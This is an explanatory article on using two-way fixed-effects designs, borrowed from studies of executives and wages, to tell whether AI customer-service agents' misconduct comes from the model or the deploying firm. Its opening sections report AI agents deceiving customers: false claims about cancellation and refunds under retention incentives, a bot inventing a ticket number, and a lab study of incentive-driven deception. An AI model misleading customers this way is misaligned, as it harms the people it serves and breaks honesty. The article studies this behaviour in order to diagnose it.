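# Manager fixed-effects designs as a way to separate an AI model's dispositions from a firm's incentives

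## What does it mean to separate a model's disposition from a firm's incentives?

A manager fixed-effects design is a statistical method for separating what an executive brings to a company from what the company would do under almost anyone. Economists follow executives who work for more than one company and check whether their habits, such as a readiness to borrow or to buy up rivals, recur at the next one. The same reasoning could apply to AI models, because many firms now use the same model, each with its own instructions and targets. If a kind of misconduct appears wherever firms use a given model, the model is the likely source. If it persists at one firm after a change of model, the firm is the more likely source.

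### A customer-service agent that misleads

A hypothetical streaming company runs its support chat with an AI agent, a language model that can read and change customers' accounts. The company judges the agent by the share of customers asking to cancel who end up staying. An auditor reads a sample of transcripts and finds that the agent told the customer something false in 12% of them. It told some customers that cancelling requires thirty days' notice, when it requires none, and others that they couldn't get a refund, when the company's own terms allowed one.

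One explanation is that the model has a disposition to mislead, where a disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way that a model carries from one deployment to another. The term doesn't imply intent. The rival explanation is that the firm rewards misleading statements, perhaps without wanting them. On this account, the fault lies in the firm's incentive system (the targets, rewards, instructions and permissions under which the model works), which makes a false statement the easiest way to get a good score.

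Human staff have faced the same incentive. AOL required its call-centre staff to "save" a minimum percentage of customers who tried to cancel, and CBS News' *AOL Settles Cancellations Suit* reports that employees could earn tens of thousands of dollars by retaining subscribers. About 300 customers complained to New York's attorney general, and AOL paid $1.25 million in penalties and costs. A later settlement, the Florida Attorney General's *Assurance of Voluntary Compliance*, records complaints that some staff misled members about cancellation or credit procedures to produce a save. AOL admitted no wrongdoing in either case, but the Los Angeles Times (2005) reported that it would stop tying bonuses to minimum save rates nationwide.

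The incentive now applies to AI agents too. Sierra, which sells them for customer service, charges clients by results, and its *Outcome-based pricing for AI agents* lists "a saved cancellation" among the results a client might pay for. This shows that the streaming company's reward is an ordinary commercial arrangement, though it is not evidence that Sierra's agents mislead anyone.

Real incidents tend to fit both explanations, the model's disposition and the firm's incentives. KIRO 7's *A customer service bot said it filed this man's help ticket* describes a Facebook user in Washington State who asked the support bot whether it was really escalating his problem. The bot said it was and gave him a case number. When he pressed, it wrote that it had made the number up. Natasha Jaques, an AI researcher at the University of Washington, told the station that a fake ticket number is a valid solution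 for a bot optimised for user satisfaction. She also said the company had a motive, since a frustrated customer costs it less than a conversation with a human. The transcript fits both accounts, and the bot's confession does little to help distinguish them because the same system generated it in reply to a leading question.

Liability is a separate matter. The law can hold a firm liable for its chatbot's answer without finding what caused it, so a firm that pays still has to decide what to fix. Air Canada argued that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and lost. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) describes courts, regulators and insurers making businesses pay for answers that their chatbots invent.

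### Why one firm with one model cannot settle it

At the streaming company, every contact combines the same model with the same targets. Reading ten times as many transcripts would give a more precise figure than 12%, but would not show how much of it comes from the model and how much from the targets. AOL had many employees under one bonus scheme and, according to the Florida settlement, ran statistical checks for outliers among them. An employee who misled far more callers than colleagues did under the same rules would stand out. A firm with one model cannot make this comparison, because the same model handles every contact.

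The remedy depends on whether the model or the company's targets are at fault. If the model is at fault, the company should replace it or press the developer to retrain it. If the targets are at fault, a new model working under them may soon produce much the same transcripts, so the company should change what it rewards, as AOL did.

In a laboratory, researchers can vary the model and the incentive separately. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) reports such an experiment with eighteen models and eight types of customer service, including subscription cancellation. All the models had the same tools and prompts. Before each conversation, the researchers asked the model in neutral terms what the customer was entitled to. They scored only conversations in which the customer was owed something and the model had answered correctly, which made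 them less likely to mistake ignorance for deceit. They ran each case once with a plain instruction to follow policy and again with a private note that described the company's interest in refusing but never mentioned lying.

Without the incentive, every model with a reported figure made false claims in at most 2.1% of conversations. With it, GPT-5.5 made none, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro made them in 52% to 54% of conversations, depending on how trusting the customer was at the start. So both the incentive and the model mattered a great deal. But the customers were simulated and the incentives were blunt. In the refund cases, the note told the agent to avoid paying cash "by any means available", which goes further than a retention bonus. To learn what happens at actual firms, a researcher has to study the combinations of model and firm that already exist.

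### The idea in a two-by-two table

Suppose the auditor can also examine a second company, firm B, which sells a similar subscription but does not reward retention. Each firm has used two models, X and Y. The invented rates below show the share of contacts in which the agent misled the customer.

| | Firm A (rewards retention) | Firm B (no such reward) | Difference between firms |
|---|---|---|---|
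| Model X | 12% | 4% | 8 points |
| Model Y | 9% | 1% | 8 points |
| Difference between models | 3 points | 3 points | |

Model X misleads in 3 more contacts per hundred than model Y, at either firm. Firm A's customers meet 8 more misleading contacts per hundred than firm B's, under either model. Three numbers therefore reproduce all four rates:

misleading rate = 1 + 3 (if the model is X) + 8 (if the firm is A)

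The 3-point difference between the models is the model effect, the part of measured conduct that goes with the model across firms. The 8-point difference between the firms is the firm effect, the part that stays with the firm whichever model it uses. The table can only establish these differences, because adding 2 points to the constants for both models and subtracting 2 from those for both firms would leave every rate unchanged. A model effect therefore compares one model with another and cannot show that a model is honest in any absolute sense.

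Replacing X with Y would lower firm A's rate from 12% to 9%, while becoming like firm B would lower it to 4%. But becoming like firm B may take more than new targets, because the firm effect covers everything lasting about a firm, including its customers, its products and the clarity of its refund policy as well as its incentive system. The table alone doesn't show how much of the 8-point difference comes from the retention reward.

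The auditor can estimate both effects without the full table. Suppose the auditor had seen only firm A with model X and firm B with model Y. The 11-point gap could be due entirely to the model, entirely to the firm, or to any mix of the two. Now suppose firm A replaces X with Y and its rate falls from 12% to 9%. That puts the model effect at 3 points and leaves 8 for the firm. It also implies that model X at firm B would mislead in 4% of contacts, which the auditor can test if firm B ever uses X.

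Real studies do the same calculation with many firms and models at once. They need panel data, which are records of the same firms over several periods, and the records must show which model each firm was using. A regression then estimates a separate constant, called a fixed effect, for every model and every firm. It captures whatever about the model or firm does not change over the period. Labour economists use this method to separate the effects of workers and employers on wages, and Bonhomme, Lamadon and Manresa (2026) describe the same limitation there in *A Users' Guide to Uncovering Worker and Firm Effects*. If a firm's workers never leave and it hires nobody new, no calculation can show whether high wages there are due to the workers or the firm.

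### What the table takes for granted

The calculation works only if model X is the same at firm A and firm B. A shared product name does not guarantee this, since a developer can change the model behind the name. Firms also surround a model with a scaffold: the system prompt (standing instructions that accompany every conversation), tools, memory, filters and the control loop that runs them. Suppose firm B has a filter that stops false statements about refunds. If the filter works equally well on both models, it lowers firm B's rate of false statements under both, and the comparison correctly includes it in the firm effect. But if the filter comes packaged with model Y, the comparison wrongly attributes the filter's effect to the model. Pricing can cause the same error. If a supplier charges every client for each cancellation its agent prevents, an arrangement Sierra describes as possible,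 an incentive comes with the agent to each firm, and the comparison would attribute that incentive's effect to the model.

The method also assumes that when a firm changes models, nothing else that affects the outcome changes unmeasured at the same time. Suppose firm A dropped model X just after a regulator's warning, and its managers rewrote the agent's instructions in the same week. The new instructions alone could explain the fall from 12% to 9%, and the two models might be equally honest. A lasting preference is less of a problem, because if cautious firms always favour a certain model, their own constants absorb the caution. Bonhomme and colleagues call the corresponding assumption about workers central to the wage method and say it remains controversial.

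The design also assumes that the gap between two models is the same at every firm. In the table it is 3 points at both firms. But if model X misled in only 1% of contacts at firm B, it would differ from Y by 3 points at the firm that profits from retention and not at all at firm B. An average model effect of 1.5 points would then be wrong for both firms. Laboratory results suggest that the gap does vary with incentives. The eighteen customer-service models were nearly indistinguishable without an incentive and far apart with one, and *The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) found that adding one paragraph about profit moved some models' judgments by more than 15 points and others' hardly at all. Of the three assumptions, I expect this one to fail first in practice.

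Whether model and firm effects add up also depends on the unit of measurement. In the same table, the gap between models X and Y is equal at both firms in percentage points, but X misleads a third more often than Y at firm A and four times as often at firm B. Wage studies usually use logarithms, where equal gaps mean equal percentage differences. A study of AI models would have to choose a scale and justify it.

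### The analogy with executives

The streaming company's problem also arises with a chief executive who spends a whole career at one company. The executive's influence and the company's always occur together, so the data cannot separate them. *Managing with Style* (Bertrand and Schoar, 2003) calls the two "perfectly co-linear". When an executive moves, researchers can compare the executive's habits at the two companies. Habits that reappear in the new job resemble a model's disposition, and the old employer's bonus plan, board and traditions resemble the incentive system and the rest of the firm effect. The analogy is imperfect because an executive has to leave one job to take the next, and learns on the way, whereas a thousand firms can use one fixed version of a model on the same day. But firms choose both their executives and their models. Because companies do not hire executives at random,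 Bertrand and Schoar did not claim to measure the causal effect of executives.

For AI models, this design is so far only a proposal, though researchers have tested its parts separately. The two-way comparison comes from studies of workers and executives, and the evidence that models respond differently to the same incentive comes from experiments with simulated customers. How much to trust the combination depends a good deal on how well the method has worked for executives, where economists have had two decades to look for its faults.

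## How do economists separate an executive's style from the firm?

Bertrand and Schoar used records of who ran large American companies between 1969 and 1999. The Forbes 800 files covered the chief executives of the 800 largest firms, and the Execucomp database covered the five best-paid executives at 1,500 listed firms from 1992 onwards. Bertrand and Schoar kept only firms where at least one executive also appeared at another firm in the data, and required at least three years at each so that the executive had time to affect the firm. That left about 600 firms and just over 500 executives, who stayed just over five years at each firm on average.

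Of these executives, 117 moved from one chief executive job to another and 58 from one chief financial officer job to another. Many of the rest ran divisions. Nearly two-thirds of the moves between chief executive jobs were to a different industry, which makes it less likely that a habit recurred only because both firms were in the same business. The firms were unusually large, with average sales about twice those of listed companies in general, because executives who leave small firms often go to jobs that the databases do not cover.

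### The regression

For each company policy, Bertrand and Schoar estimated an equation of this form:

y_ft = α_t + γ_f + βX_ft + λ_CEO + λ_CFO + λ_Others + ε_ft

Here y_ft is the policy of firm f in year t, for example its leverage (debt as a share of debt plus shareholders' equity). The year effect α_t absorbs whatever happened to all firms that year, such as a recession. The firm effect γ_f absorbs the firm's lasting habits. X_ft covers measured conditions that change over time, such as size and profitability. The three λ terms are the constants for individual executives, grouped into chief executives, chief financial officers and others. Each executive has one constant, which applies at both firms but only in the years the executive works there. The last term, ε_ft, is the unexplained remainder.

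Suppose a company's leverage averages 30% under other executives and 38% while one finance chief is there. At her next company, it averages 45% without her and 53% with her. Adding 8 points for her fits the data at both companies. If she had spent the whole period at the first company, a firm effect of 30 with a personal effect of 8 would fit the data as well as a firm effect of 38 with a personal effect of zero.

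If an executive works at only one company, and for only part of the period, the regression could still estimate a constant for her by comparing the company's years with and without her. But anything else that changed at the company in those years would also affect the constant, so Bertrand and Schoar left such executives' constants out of the main analysis. When they included them as a check, the executive effects were even stronger.

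### What the executives' constants explained

Bertrand and Schoar measured executives' contribution by how much adjusted R-squared rose when they added the executives' constants to the regression. R-squared is the share of the variation in a policy that a regression accounts for. The adjusted version deducts something for every constant, which matters here because the full regressions used about 450 constants, and even meaningless ones would raise the unadjusted R-squared. The table gives the results for eight policies and outcomes, along with two further tests.

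| Policy or outcome | Adjusted R-squared without executives | Adjusted R-squared with executives | Carry-over to second firm | Carry-over with false arrival date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acquisitions per year | 25% | 36% | 0.49 | −0.02 |
| Interest coverage (earnings relative to interest owed) | 31% | 41% | not reported | not reported |
| Leverage | 39% | 41% | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| Dividends relative to earnings | 65% | 72% | 0.80 | 0.06 |
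| Cash holdings | 77% | 80% | 0.74 | 0.05 |
| Capital expenditure | 91% | 96% | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Overheads relative to sales | 46% | 83% | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Return on assets | 72% | 77% | 0.31 | 0.02 |

The chief executive did not always have the strongest effect. Chief executives' constants alone added 3 of the 11 points for acquisitions, and most of the rest came from division heads and chief operating officers. For interest coverage, chief executives added nothing and chief financial officers had the strongest effect. For leverage, the textbook example of a financial choice, managers' constants added only 2 points, and those of chief executives were jointly indistinguishable from zero.

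Where executives mattered, the differences between them were large. An executive at the 25th percentile for acquisitions was associated with about 0.5 fewer acquisitions a year, and one at the 75th percentile with about 0.4 more, at firms that averaged less than one a year.

### Did the habit travel, and did it arrive with the executive?

The fit could improve even if executives carried no habits from one firm to the next. An executive who happened to be present during one burst of acquisitions could get a high constant even if nothing similar occurred at the second firm. Bertrand and Schoar therefore calculated how far each firm's policy in each year departed from what the firm, the year and the measured conditions would predict. They averaged these departures over an executive's stay at each firm, then regressed the average at the second firm on the average at the first. A coefficient of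 1 would mean that the whole departure reappeared at the second firm, and a coefficient of 0 would mean that none of it did.

The coefficient for leverage was 0.40, which the paper rounds up to about half. One extra point of debt at an executive's first firm was associated with roughly half an extra point at the second. Dividends and cash carried over more strongly. Capital expenditure hardly carried over, although adding a constant for each executive had raised its R-squared by 5 points. The contrast is starker for overheads, where R-squared rose by 37 points but the carry-over was only 0.14. The carry-over is more relevant than the rise in R-squared to a claim about dispositions, because it directly compares an executive's conduct at two firms.

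A strong carry-over could also appear if executives had no styles but boards believed they did. A board that had already decided to expand might hire someone whose last company happened to be buying rivals. Acquisitions would then be high at both firms without the executive causing them at either. In that case, some of the change at the second firm should begin before the executive arrives. Bertrand and Schoar checked for this with a placebo test, which reruns the analysis on false dates, where a sound method should find no effect. They pretended that each executive had joined the second firm three years early and left on the true arrival date. The carry-over almost vanished, falling to 0.02 for leverage, and only two of the eleven policies and outcomes they tested gave a statistically significant result.

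The placebo test makes it unlikely that firms were already changing course before the executive arrived. But Bertrand and Schoar acknowledged in a footnote that it cannot rule out the possibility that a board chose a new strategy, hired someone to suit it and waited for that person to start. Because "there is no such thing as a random allocation of top executives to firms", they aimed only to find out whether policies change systematically with who is in charge. Later researchers challenged even that narrower finding.

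The method also leaves out most people who never change employer, and a firm that recruits from outside may be looking for an unusually strong style. Bertrand and Schoar were somewhat reassured that the median executive's constant was close to zero for most policies. But the median could also be close to zero if some firms hired unusually bold outsiders and others hired cautious ones.

### The general model of workers and firms

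Labour economists had already developed a more general version of the method to study wages. Some firms pay more than others, either because they pay everyone generously or because they employ people who would earn well anywhere. Abowd, Kramarz and Margolis (1999), in *High Wage Workers and High Wage Firms*, separated the two explanations with records of over a million French workers at more than 500,000 firms. Economists call their model AKM, after their initials. In its basic form it is:

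log wage_it = βX_it + θ_i + ψ_j + ε_it

The wage is what worker i earns at firm j in year t. X_it covers measured characteristics that change over time, such as experience. The worker effect θ_i is the same at every job the person holds, and the firm effect ψ_j is the same for everyone who works at the firm. In the French data, worker effects accounted for more of the variation in pay than firm effects did, and for about 90% of the pay differences between industries.

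The model's first main assumption is additivity, which the two-by-two table of AI models also relied on. Under additivity, a move from firm 1 to firm 2 changes everyone's pay by the same percentage, however much they earn, and a move in the other direction exactly reverses the change. This strong assumption lets researchers predict what a worker would earn at a firm where they have never worked. Some newer models relax it by allowing interactions between workers and firms.

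The second assumption is exogenous mobility, which means that the unexplained shocks to pay, ε_it, must be unrelated to which workers are at which firms throughout the period. Able workers can still move to high-paying firms, because θ and ψ absorb lasting differences between workers and between firms. But workers must not leave because of a year of unusually low pay. If many did, part of their apparent raise at the next firm would only be a return to normal pay, and the model would wrongly attribute it to the new employer. The assumption also rules out lasting effects of an old employer on pay at a new one. Among executives, the equivalent violation occurs when a board adopts a new strategy and hires someone to fit it at the same time.

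Researchers can look for some violations by plotting pay in the years around a move. Bonhomme and colleagues describe a German study by Card, Heining and Kline that found no dip in earnings before workers changed jobs, which is some evidence for the second assumption. In their own earlier work on Swedish data, the additive model approximated the spread of wages reasonably well, but they also found interactions between workers and firms, lasting effects of past employers and failures of exogenous mobility.

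Even when the assumptions hold, a worker effect may not measure anything as simple as ability. Abowd, Kramarz and Margolis showed this with small invented economies in *High Wage Workers and High Wage Firms* (1994), the working paper that preceded the article. In one economy, some firms paid a bonus to workers who passed a test, and workers differed in a hidden trait that made passing more likely. The estimated effect for a worker at one of these firms depended on both that worker's hidden trait and the traits of colleagues. The estimated effects therefore did not cleanly separate the incentive scheme from the differences between workers.

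### Connected sets

As in the two-by-two table, researchers can estimate only differences between effects. They therefore choose a reference point (normalisation), usually by setting the average firm effect to zero. The estimates are then differences from that average.

One reference point is enough only if workers' moves link all the firms, directly or indirectly. If some workers have moved between firms 1 and 3 and others between firms 2 and 3, a researcher can compare firms 1 and 2 by comparing each with firm 3 and subtracting. To find all the workers and firms that can be compared this way, the researcher starts with any worker and adds every firm that has employed that worker, then everyone who has worked at those firms, then all their other employers, and so on until the group stops growing. The result is called a connected set. No worker has moved between connected sets, so a researcher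 cannot tell from the data whether the firms in one pay better than the firms in another. Most studies keep only the largest set, which tends to drop some small firms.

Within a connected set, researchers commonly divide up the variation in wages, after removing the effect of measured characteristics:

variance of log wages = Var(θ) + Var(ψ) + 2Cov(θ, ψ) + Var(ε)

The first two terms are the contributions of differences between workers and between firms. The covariance term reflects sorting, and is positive when high-wage workers tend to work at high-paying firms and would be zero if people moved at random. For American earnings between 2007 and 2013, Bonhomme and colleagues cite estimates of 59% for workers, 10% for firms and 13% for sorting, with the rest unexplained.

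The same approach works outside the labour market. Bonhomme and colleagues describe a study in which Finkelstein, Gentzkow and Williams investigated why some parts of America use so much more health care than others by following patients who moved between regions. Both the place effect, which could include doctors' incentives, and the patient effect, which could include ill health, mattered a good deal.

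### Movers only, or everyone linked to a mover?

Few executives change companies. In *Managerial Attributes and Executive Compensation*, Graham, Li and Qiu (2011) examined the pay of 25,586 executives at American listed firms and found that only 1,256 of them, about 5%, had worked at more than one firm in the data. When they applied Bertrand and Schoar's approach, they restricted the regression to these movers and left out the other 95%. The AKM method uses the same movers to learn about their colleagues, which let them include 15,352 executives at the same 1,272 firms where the movers had worked.

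Firm effects also let economists compare executives who never changed companies. If an executive who moved between companies A and B earned 20% more at A, the firm effect of A is 20% higher. If someone who has spent a whole career at A earns 30% more than a lifelong employee of B, roughly 20 points of that gap come from differences between the companies and the rest from differences between the two people.

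Executives mattered more than firms under both methods, but the size of the gap differed. With movers only, the executives' constants accounted for 39% of the explained variation in pay and the firms' constants for 19%. With the connected sample, the figures were 54% and 5%. Graham and colleagues traced the discrepancy to two causes. First, the movers did not form a single connected set, so the effects in different groups had different reference points. Making these reference points comparable changed the movers-only figures to 45% and 11% with the same data. The rest of the discrepancy came from adding colleagues who had never moved, because a firm effect cannot explain pay differences between people who have only ever worked at the same firm. The percentage that a study attributes to people rather than firms therefore depends partly on its choice of sample and reference point. The estimates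 for individual movers were more stable, with a correlation of 0.77 between the two methods.

Separating the effect of the person from the effect of the job can substantially change a conclusion. Chief executives earned about 150% more than other top executives with similar measured characteristics. But when Graham and colleagues followed the same people before and after promotion, they found that becoming chief executive raised pay by only about 35%, so most of the gap reflected differences between the people who got the job and those who didn't.

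The connected-set method suits pay because each executive has a separate salary, whereas all of a company's executives share one level of debt. Graham and colleagues also applied the method to leverage, but there the constant for an executive who never changed companies just reflects the company's debt during that person's years there. Bertrand and Schoar had set aside that kind of evidence. An AI model's rate of misleading statements is closer to pay, since a firm that runs two models can calculate a rate for each.

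### What goes wrong when few people move

These methods depend entirely on people who move between firms, even for what the connected-set method infers about people who stayed. When only a few moves link two firms, luck can be mistaken for a firm effect. Suppose all firms actually pay the same, but the only person to move between two of them gets 10% more at the second because of an unusually good year. The estimated difference between the firms will be 10%.

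With many movers, good and bad luck would largely cancel out. With few, the errors remain, and they do not cancel across firms when a researcher calculates a variance, because squaring makes every error positive. If the errors are unrelated to the true effects:

variance of estimated firm effects = variance of true firm effects + variance of the errors

This is limited-mobility bias, and it makes firms look more different from one another than they are. It also hides sorting, because the worker and firm effects together have to fit the observed wage. When chance pushes a firm's estimate too high, it pushes the estimates for the firm's workers too low, so high-paying firms seem to employ lower-wage workers than they do. A larger dataset does not help unless it also contains more moves per firm.

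Andrews and colleagues showed the problem in a German study by shrinking their own sample. With the full sample, the estimated correlation between worker and firm effects was positive and fairly large. As they cut the sample, leaving fewer movers at the average firm, the estimate fell towards zero or below, although the labour market was the same. Bonhomme and colleagues, who reproduce the study, recommend this exercise to anyone who uses the method.

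They also recommend correcting the estimates. One family of corrections calculates the error expected from the pattern of moves and the unexplained variation in wages, then subtracts it. The simplest version assumes that the unexplained variation is the same for everyone, and a later one drops that assumption. In data from five countries, Bonhomme and colleagues report that firm effects accounted for 12% to 24% of the variation in wages before the simple correction and 5% to 17% after it. The sorting term was negative in three of the five countries before the correction and positive in all five after it, at 4% to 13%.

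The same bias affects executives' constants, many of which are estimated from two stays of about five years each. Bertrand and Schoar gave less weight to the least precise constants when describing how widely executives differ, but they did not subtract the remaining error, so their figures probably overstate the spread. Averages are more reliable because the errors tend to cancel when a researcher compares the mean effect of one large group of firms with that of another.

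## Did the findings about executive style survive later tests?

The findings survived only in part. Two later studies could not confirm that executives carry fixed financial habits from one firm to the next. Both found that such habits appear in the usual statistics even when researchers assign executives to firms at random. Experiments and job rotations give better evidence that individual managers matter, but that evidence concerns how well managers perform, with little on which policies they favour.

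### Departures that the board did not choose

Bertrand and Schoar could not rule out that a board first chose a new strategy and then hired someone to suit it. Fee, Hadlock and Pierce (2013), in *Managers with and without Style*, addressed this by separating chief executive departures that the board probably wanted from those it did not control. An early version of the study, presented by Small (2011) in *Managers Who Lack Style*, covered 8,615 firms between 1990 and 2007. The departures outside the board's control were due to deaths, health problems and, in some of the analysis, ordinary retirements.

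If executives differ in style, an executive's death should raise debt at firms where the successor is bolder and lower it at others. These changes might average out to zero, but they should be larger than firms' usual changes. Fee and colleagues found that they were not larger, and the early version of their paper reported no significant abnormal change in growth, investment, leverage or profitability. However, policies did change by unusually large amounts after departures that the board had probably chosen.

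The changes were larger at firms with a deeper pool of candidates. Fee and colleagues took this as a sign that executives do have styles and that boards choose with those styles in mind. The simplest explanation for the changes is that these boards wanted a new direction and replaced the chief executive as part of it, but the depth of the pool would matter little if any competent successor could carry out the board's plan.

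The result for deaths and illnesses also has a weakness. A board that suddenly loses its chief executive may appoint someone similar for continuity, in which case policy would stay the same even if executives in general differed greatly. Hospitalisations avoid this problem because the firm loses its chief executive temporarily, without choosing a new one. *The Effect of Managers on Systematic Risk* (Schoar, Yeung and Zuo, 2020) cites a study by Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon that used hospitalisations this way and found that chief executives significantly affected investment and profitability. Those results suggest that a firm runs differently without its chief executive, but they do not show that the executive would run another firm the same way.

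Fee and colleagues concluded that executives do not carry their styles from one employer to the next. They did not find the strong correlation that Bertrand and Schoar had reported between an executive's effects at the old and new firms.

### Why the usual test finds style too easily

Researchers often judge executives' constants with an F-test, which compares the improvement in fit from adding the constants with the variation that remains unexplained:

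F = [(R²_with − R²_without) / q] ÷ [(1 − R²_with) / (N − k)]

Here q is the number of executives' constants, N the number of observations, and k the number of constants and coefficients in the full regression. If executives make no difference and each year's luck is independent of the last, F should be close to 1. Researchers treat a value well above 1 as evidence of style.

But a firm's debt changes slowly. Suppose a chance event pushes a company's leverage 10 points above normal, and 80% of the gap remains each year. An executive who arrives in the year of the event and stays for five years will average 6.7 points above the company's norm without having done anything. If the gap had disappeared after one year, the average would have been 2 points. With this much persistence, the variance of a five-year average is about 3.6 times what it would be if the years were independent. This extra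 variance raises F, and so does the similarity between years within a stay, which makes the unexplained variation look small.

Adjusted R-squared does not correct for persistence, because it rises whenever the F-statistic for the added variables exceeds 1. The gains in adjusted R-squared that Bertrand and Schoar reported could therefore come partly from persistence.

*A critical assessment of the two-way fixed-effects model for firm-level dependent variables* (Carow, 2024) describes how Fee and colleagues demonstrated the problem. They took chief executives who had changed firms and randomly assigned them to other firms, and the constants remained statistically significant. They then replaced the firms' actual policies with simulated numbers in which each year's value depended partly on the previous year's. The constants were still significant, although no executive could have influenced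 the numbers.

Even when the F-test's assumptions hold, a significant result implies only that at least one executive's constant differs from zero. A few unusual executives among hundreds could produce it.

Researchers also disagreed about how much of chief executives' apparent effect on company performance was luck, with estimates ranging from most of it to almost none. As Carow recounts, Fitza found that adding a constant for each chief executive raised the variation a model explained by about 18 percentage points, but would raise it by about 13 points even if performance were random. Quigley and Graffin replied that a different statistical model cut the random part to 0.1 points. Fitza then argued that his result also held under their type of model.

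### Shuffling the executives

Jarosiewicz and Ross (2023), in *Revisiting managerial "style"*, tried to reproduce Bertrand and Schoar's results and got generally weaker ones. They then shuffled the data by assigning each executive's stay at a firm to a randomly chosen firm where the executive had not worked. If the constants measure what executives do, they should explain much less in the shuffled data, but they generally explained about as much as in the real data. According to Carow, significant effects were more common after shuffling than before across 14 policies and outcomes and three groups of executives.

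Jarosiewicz and Ross also repeated the comparison between an executive's two firms with shuffled stays. This comparison had seemed the strongest part of the original evidence. Carow reports that they still found similar correlations. Persistence alone does not obviously explain this, because the shuffled stays were at unrelated firms. The original carry-over of 0.40 for leverage is hard to interpret without knowing what the same calculation gives for executives assigned to random firms.

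Jarosiewicz and Ross concluded that much of the apparent explanatory power of executives' fixed effects may be a statistical artefact. They did not rule out executive style, which they suggested may be too complex to detect in company accounts.

### When shuffling fails to detect real effects

Shuffling can also lead a researcher to dismiss real individual effects as an artefact, because the F-test can stay significant after the shuffle. Carow simulated datasets in which he knew whether individuals mattered. Each covered 100 firms over 15 years, but the number of people per firm and the number who moved varied. In 10,000 datasets where individuals did matter, the F-test was significant every time. After he shuffled people among firms, it was still significant in 8,774.

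In another 10,000 datasets, firms differed from one another but individuals had no effect. The F-test still found individual effects in 2,489 of them, mostly where few people moved, including all 1,000 datasets with only 5% movers. The regression can attribute a lasting feature of a firm to people who never leave it. Shuffling does little to expose the mistake, because swapping two people who each spent the same years at a single firm leaves the pattern of moves unchanged.

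The share of variation that the regression attributes to individuals was a better guide than the F-test. Shuffling lowered this share in 9,064 of 10,000 datasets where individuals mattered, and in about half of the datasets where only firms mattered.

Carow therefore recommends comparing the effect of shuffling on the real data with its effect on simulated data in which individuals are known to matter:

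1. Run the regression on the real data and record the share of variation that it attributes to individuals.
2. Assign people's stays to random firms, keep the dates, and run the regression again. Repeat this many times, because a single shuffle can give an unusual result, and record how much the share falls.
3. Go back to the real record of who worked where and when, but replace the outcome with an artificial one. For each firm and year, add up invented effects for the people present, an invented firm effect and random noise.
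4. Shuffle the artificial data in the same way and record how much the share falls.
5. Compare the two results. If the share falls in the artificial data but not in the real data, individuals probably have no lasting effects of the kind that the regression assumes. If it falls in neither, the test cannot detect such effects in this dataset.

Carow applied the procedure to 4,076 supervisory board members at 156 listed German firms. Only 11% appeared at more than one firm. In the artificial data, shuffling lowered the share for individuals in 90 of 100 runs, and the average fell from 19% to 15%. In the real data, the share for return on equity rose in all 100 shuffles, and the shares for return on assets and stock returns rose in more than half. Carow concluded that the results for all three measures were inconsistent with individual directors having their own lasting effects.

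This conclusion depends on how directors' influences combine. Carow's benchmark added them up, which gives individuals a lot of influence on boards that average 14 members. When he averaged their effects instead, shuffling lowered the share in only 47 of 100 runs, so the test could no longer detect effects he had built into the data. He prefers the sum for this dataset because the test works with it, but that is not evidence that influence on real boards combines that way. His results also come from German directors, so they do not settle whether the American executives in the original study had styles.

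### Several people, one outcome

Suppose a finance chief and an operating chief join a firm on the same day and leave together. Because the firm has one leverage figure for both of them, the regression gives them the same estimated effect, even if only one of them influenced borrowing.

In Carow's simulations, this pulled the estimates toward zero. People with unusually strong effects tend to have colleagues whose effects are closer to average, and the shared outcome mixes their contributions. The problem grew with the size of the group. When the outcome depended on the group's average, the true effects had an average size of about 0.8. The estimates fell short by about 0.32 when firms had an average of 1.3 people at a time and by 0.74 when they had eight, partly because each person counts for less in the average of a larger group.

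Attenuation also weakens any measured link between executives' effects and their age, training or other traits. It works in the opposite direction to limited-mobility bias, but the two errors need not cancel out. Carow found no such attenuation when each person had a separate outcome, such as a salary.

### The case for real effects on risk

Schoar and colleagues applied the original method to beta, a measure of how strongly a company's share price moves with the stock market. They followed 1,683 executives across 1,675 American firms between 1992 and 2016. Adding the executives' constants raised adjusted R-squared from 43% to 50%. Of 1,628 constants, 703 were significant at the 5% level, compared with about 81 expected by chance.

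81 is the right comparison only if the tests give false positives at the stated rate, which the critics dispute. Carow objects that the number expected by chance depends on the structure of the data, including how many executives move between firms. Schoar and colleagues used standard errors that allow for correlated observations when they tested individual constants. But most of these executives worked at only two firms in the data, which is very few for that correction to work well.

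They also plotted beta for the two years before and after each hire. At firms that hired an executive with a risk-raising style, beta rose immediately and stayed higher. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because they had classified the executives using data that included those same years, so some rise was almost inevitable.

A link to the executives' early careers is harder to dismiss. Executives who turned 24 during a recession had effects on beta that were 0.24 lower on average, a large difference given that the middle half of all executives' effects spanned 0.36. If these effects reflected only luck at the firms where executives later worked, they should not be related to the economy decades earlier. The relationship was significant at the 5% level, but Schoar and colleagues found no relationship for the other two traits they tested, age and gender.

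Like Bertrand and Schoar, they acknowledge that boards may have hired people whose styles fit the firm's needs. This may not matter much to an investor who wants to predict a company's risk, but it matters a great deal to anyone who wants to know what would happen if the company replaced the executive and changed nothing else.

Coles and Li (2023), in *An Empirical Assessment of Empirical Corporate Finance*, applied the connected-set method to 20 areas of research. The explanatory share of managers' constants ranged from 0.155 for firm risk to 0.579 for the sensitivity of executives' wealth to the share price. But a large share does not answer the critics, because Jarosiewicz and Ross found that constants for randomly placed executives could also explain a lot. The result for executives' wealth is easier to accept because that sensitivity is measured separately for each executive.

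### Managers assigned by lottery or rotation

Random assignment removes the board's choice. Weidmann, Vecci and colleagues (2024), in *How Do You Identify A Good Manager?*, ran a laboratory experiment in which teams of one manager and two workers solved numerical, spatial and analytical problems. Each manager led four randomly assigned teams in turn. The researchers had already tested everyone's individual skills, so they could predict how well each team should do. They then checked whether the teams of the same manager consistently did better or worse than predicted:

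actual score − predicted score = manager effect + remaining error

A manager one standard deviation above average raised a team's performance by about 0.23 standard deviations, almost twice the effect of an equally good worker. Four teams were too few to measure any one manager precisely, so Weidmann and colleagues focused on how widely managers differed.

To test whether luck could explain the differences, the researchers simulated 5,000 other random allocations of people to teams and counted how often the managers appeared to differ by more than they had in the experiment. This resembles the shuffled test for executives but has a firmer basis. The researchers had assigned people to teams at random, so repeating the random assignment shows what chance would produce. Boards do not choose executives at random, and shuffling executives also changes who works with whom and which firms share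 an executive.

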